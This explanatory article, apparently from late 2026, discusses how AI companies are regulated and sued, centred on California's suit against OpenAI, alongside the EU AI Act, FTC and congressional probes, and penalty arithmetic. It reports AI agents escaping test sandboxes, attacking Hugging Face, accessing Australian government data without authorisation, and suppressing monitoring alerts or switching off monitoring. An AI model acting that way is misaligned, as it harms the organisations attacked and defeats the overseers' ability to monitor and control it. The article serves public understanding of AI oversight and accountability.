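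Trump's veto is the greater obstacle. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, so 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives would have to vote against him. Few of the stricter proposals are likely to get that far. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists. A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would require companies to keep the technical means to shut down their systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Lieu's bill has the better chance because it lets companies keep developing AI unless such an incident occurs.

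A sweeping ban on state AI laws is now very unlikely. The Senate rejected one 99 to 1 under Republican control, and Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote in the new Congress. Supporters could still try to add a ban to the year-end defence bill in the weeks before that Congress begins, but the AI proposals that Lau and colleagues describe for that bill concern chip exports to China.

A compromise is possible because each side has something the other wants. Trump and much of the industry want uniform rules, while many Democrats want mandatory audits and a power to halt dangerous models. The Senate's September draft combined both sides' demands. Trahan's revised bill would let stricter state laws survive, so it offers Trump much less, and he may see little reason to sign it. Congressional Democrats also have internal disputes to settle. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against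 a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

Congressional investigations are the most likely outcome, because subpoenas do not need the president's signature. A narrow duty to report incidents also has a fair chance of becoming law, particularly if its supporters attach it to a spending or defence bill that Trump wants. The new House will include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and SB 1047 in the California legislature and now proposes federal safety standards with independent verification and fines.

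The states may act first. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. If several of these states copy Illinois, companies will face more audits and regulators, and the industry would gain more from a federal law that replaced the state laws. Democrats could then ask for more in exchange, including the power to stop a model, which no state has been willing to create.

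## What regulators and courts have enforced so far

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. It was the first suit by a state over the AI cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Bonta relied on two laws that long predate frontier AI, a ban on unfair competition and an 1872 nuisance statute. No court has ruled on the case.

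### California's case against OpenAI

The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them without adequate supervision, in an environment that was "flawed and exploitable". The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", which means it thinks they are true but has not yet proved them.

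The first claim uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public when it said that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. According to the state, OpenAI broke its internal policies and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the claim also covers the agents' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, including access to non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026.

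California's second claim is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The traditional example is a factory whose fumes drift over a town. California argues that unsafe testing could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society. This claim does not depend on anything OpenAI said, so a company could not avoid it by keeping quiet about safety.

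Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In California, three companies that had promoted lead paint agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million towards removing it from homes, after a long nuisance case. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, because it thought nuisance law was the wrong way to regulate a product. OpenAI could argue that it has already fixed the faults that let its agents out, which would leave a judge nothing to stop. California answers that the danger continues, because OpenAI is still building more capable models.

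The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. A brief visit to a forbidden website and a two-and-a-half-day attack could each count as one incident. The count is good evidence that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated event, but it gives little indication of the total damage.

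The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. Bonta's office served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The office says it received blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A subpoena is one of the few ways outsiders can obtain evidence a company has not chosen to share, so this dispute matters for any commitment that can be enforced only if outsiders detect a breach.

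California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to test and develop its models safely. It also seeks the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

The requested order to test safely could matter more than the money, because someone outside OpenAI's management could for the first time require changes to how the company trains and tests its models. OpenAI can withdraw from its own framework, but only a court could lift the order, and ignoring it would be contempt. However, a judge would have to decide what "safely" means in a field with few agreed standards, and the case could take years. A settlement with detailed terms is more likely, and it would bind OpenAI in much the same way if a court approved it.

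OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. The objection to being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins by their models. Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Other companies' failures would not excuse OpenAI's, but they could help it argue that its precautions were normal for the industry.

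### Why the case does not rest on SB 53

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and press accounts describe only two claims. California therefore does not appear to be seeking SB 53's much larger penalties. It could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state treat a breach of another law as unfair competition.

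The older laws are easier to apply here. SB 53 covers false statements about catastrophic risk and about following a published framework, and OpenAI's assurances about ordinary test environments may not fit either category. The Unfair Competition Law applies to statements on any subject and doesn't require a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. While reviewing OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, Bonta had said that "all consumer protection laws apply" to AI, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025).

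### How consumer law reaches a voluntary promise

A false statement about a safety measure can be illegal even if no law requires the measure. Suppose a company writes on its website that staff watch every hacking test around the clock, but its records show that nobody watched at weekends. Although the company had no duty to say anything about supervision, the attorney general could argue that the statement was likely to deceive the public, and would not have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that any customer lost money.

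The statement has to be specific enough to be true or false. A court would probably dismiss "we take safety seriously" as ordinary self-praise. The intended audience also matters, and OpenAI may argue that its system cards and research posts inform experts and are not advertising. California's Supreme Court took a broad view of a similar question in 2002, when it ruled that consumer law could apply to factual claims Nike had made in press releases and letters to defend working conditions at its suppliers' factories.

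Consumer deception law discourages companies from secretly breaking a promise but does almost nothing to discourage them from openly withdrawing one. Breaking a promise about the future does not by itself make the promise false, so the state normally has to show that the company never meant to keep it, or that it kept presenting the promise as its practice after abandoning it. In February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause, which gave an attorney general little basis for a deception claim.

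Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* shows how hard it can be to enforce a promise directly. Its author, who brought a private lawsuit focused on Hawaii, wants a court to make OpenAI reinstate its 20 per cent pledge and follow safety standards it has publicly endorsed. He says the pledge covered "resources", but OpenAI spoke only of computing power, so a judge would have to decide what the company had promised before deciding whether anyone could enforce it.

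Four advocacy groups are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, using the companies' own warnings as evidence that the companies know they are endangering the public. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

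Unlike Bonta, these groups must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. The Unfair Competition Law has required this of private plaintiffs since 2004. California's Supreme Court eased the rule in 2023 by accepting that an organisation can count staff time it diverted to fight the practice. The groups might meet the requirement that way, but a judge may still be reluctant to regulate a whole industry at the request of four non-profits.

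Other states have sued under similar laws over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally in June 2026, bringing ten counts that include deceptive practices, negligence, product liability and public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reported that the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation. Eight more states, including Arizona, Kansas and Nebraska, announced separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) noted that many of the accusations resemble those that Meta settled in August. California's suit extends to what a company does with a model before anyone can buy it.

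### Do companies promise less when promises create liability?

If precise statements and candid admissions can lead to lawsuits, a careful lawyer will advise a company to make fewer of them. California's evidence includes OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. California also quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees that control could soon be lost irreversibly. The public needs to hear such disclosures and warnings, but these have now helped the state to sue.

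Some evidence suggests that companies react this way. After losing in California's Supreme Court, Nike withheld its corporate responsibility report for 2002. In June 2024 Canada began requiring companies to have adequate evidence for their environmental claims. The Pathways Alliance, a group of the country's largest oil sands producers, promptly removed almost everything from its website. OpenAI and Anthropic keep separate compliance documents, which is consistent with the same caution.

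But Nike settled the case in 2003 and ended its silence in 2005 with a report that gave the names and locations of more than 700 factories, more detail than it had given before the lawsuit. Customers and campaigners still wanted the information, and Nike evidently decided it could defend accurate statements. The Canadian example can also support either side. If the oil companies deleted claims they could not back up, the law worked as intended.

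OpenAI has also continued to make public commitments. On 16 September, in the same month that Bonta announced his investigation, it published a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. Reuters reported that OpenAI promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". This promise was more specific than its earlier ones, and OpenAI made it knowing that it was under state scrutiny. However, one announcement by a company under heavy public pressure is weak evidence about the industry, and nobody has yet seen how AI companies behave after losing such a case.

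Liability can also make a promise more valuable by giving customers a reason to believe it. A precise promise carries little risk for a company that intends to keep its word, but more for one that intends to cut corners. This works well for things a company fully controls, such as whether it has hired an auditor, but less well for containment. OpenAI may sincerely have believed that its sandboxes were secure, and a sincere company that cannot be sure of its safeguards also has a reason to be vague.

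The side effect is therefore real but manageable. A statute can require companies to describe their safeguards, as SB 53 does, so that they can't stay silent. Courts and legislators can also Distinguish between statements, and they should penalize false claims that a safeguard is in place while giving some protection to honest warnings and prompt admissions of failure. SB 53's good-faith exemption partly does this. The advocacy groups' lawsuit does the opposite, because it uses frank predictions of disaster as grounds for a court order against the people who made them.

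### The European Union's rules for the largest models

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties directly on the providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, whether or not a company has made a false statement. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

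Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must test it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. A company that had a model on the European market before August 2025 has until August 2027 to make that model comply.

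These duties are broad, so the European Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. It appeared in July 2025 and has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories to that chapter agree to write a safety framework, set criteria for acceptable risk, and go ahead with a model only if its risk meets those criteria. They agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. They also agree to involve outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

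| Company | Position when the Commission published its list in August 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral | Signed all three chapters |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter |
| Meta | Signed none |

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the Act either way. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, so it has to prove compliance by other means. If OpenAI left the Code, it would lose a convenient way of showing compliance but would still have the same legal duties. The main difference from the Seoul commitments is that a company that withdraws from those has no remaining duties under them.

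Companies write their own frameworks both under the Code and in California. But under the Code, they must give the AI Office the full text and any update within five business days of confirming it, and the Commission can reject a company's view that its safeguards are good enough. In California, the attorney general can mainly examine whether the company followed its own framework.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the source code. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

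Under Article 93, the Commission can open a dialogue with a provider before ordering a measure. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk in a particular way, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. A company that had voluntarily promised to admit outside evaluators could therefore become legally required to admit them, and could be fined for refusing.

By early December 2026, the Commission was not publicly known to have fined any general-purpose model provider under these powers. Four months is a short time for such a case. The Commission fined the social network X €120 million under another digital law in December 2025, two years after opening proceedings. The Commission does not have to announce every request for information, so it may be doing more than outsiders can see. It also has a political reason to be cautious, because Trump threatened in 2025 to impose tariffs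 on countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies.

The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which is when the attack on Hugging Face began. If a model does go on the market, the duty to manage systemic risk covers its whole life. OpenAI never meant to release the research prototype, so the prototype probably falls outside these rules, but California's nuisance claim has no such exemption.

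### Investigations in Washington and Canberra

The Federal Trade Commission enforces a national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. On 30 September 2026, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. It can demand documents and testimony, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it seeks an order, often lasting 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order.

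The Federal Trade Commission said Facebook had told users that they could keep their information private and then repeatedly made it public. Facebook settled in 2012 by accepting an order on its privacy practices, which made its voluntary promise binding. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order, far more than the first breach had cost it. The same could happen to an AI company, but the agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a deputy head of Trump's Super Intelligence Force and may not want to confront companies that the president trusts to police themselves.

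Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach. A Senate committee can subpoena records and make executives testify under oath. It cannot fine a company or order it to change a safeguard, so its influence comes from publicity and the laws it may inspire. The new Democratic majority will decide whether the inquiry continues after January.

Australia's parliament has held a hearing after OpenAI's agents got into government systems there. Its committees can summon witnesses and documents, but the maximum fine for a company in contempt of parliament is only 25,000 Australian dollars, and the committees have little practical power over executives who stay in San Francisco. American state officials have jointly demanded information from OpenAI about the July breach, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*,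 from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. The demand carries no penalty unless one of the states follows it with a subpoena or a lawsuit.

### What a breach could cost

For a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent would be $600 million. The American laws set their maximums per violation, so the total depends on how many violations a court counts.

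| Law | Maximum penalty | Violations needed to reach $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of turnover, here $600 million | 1 |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 600 |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 201 |
| California Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | 240,000 with one defendant |

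California courts have reached numbers like those in the last row. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading patients and doctors about the risks of pelvic mesh implants. The courts counted individual brochures, advertisements and other communications as violations, roughly 240,000 in all, and the penalty was $1,250 for each. If a judge instead counted each of OpenAI's 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the maximum would be $400,000. The penalty could therefore depend more on whether misleading safety statements reached thousands of Californians or only a few specialists than on how many times the agents escaped.

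A maximum fine deters a company only if the company expects to pay it. In the invented example at the start, skipping a set of safety tests saved $300 million. A $600 million fine would outweigh that saving only if the company had a more than 50 per cent chance of paying it. Before the company pays, someone has to discover the breach and a regulator then has to win a case. If the breach has a 60 per cent chance of being discovered and the regulator then has a 30 per cent chance of winning, the chance of paying is 18 per cent. The expected fine is therefore $108 million, which is less than the saving, so the company skips the tests.

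Legislators could raise the maximum fine, but at those odds it would have to exceed 8 per cent of turnover, more than the 7 per cent the AI Act allows even for banned uses of AI. If the Commission won 90 per cent of the time, the combined chance would be 54 per cent and the expected fine $324 million, so the existing maximum would be just enough. Real fines are often well below the maximum, so even these figures overstate the deterrent.

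The Commission's power to restrict a model could deter the company more than the fine. If a quarter of its turnover came from the EU, it would lose about $96 million in sales each week its products were off the market there. After just over six weeks, the lost sales would exceed the maximum fine.

Finding out about incidents is still the weakest part of enforcement. AI companies have often disclosed their agents' break-ins weeks or months afterwards, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters. California's suit could make incidents easier to uncover, even if the penalty is small. If the case survives OpenAI's first attempts to dismiss it, the state will be able to demand internal records and question OpenAI's employees under oath, and the company will have to answer or explain to a judge why it should not.
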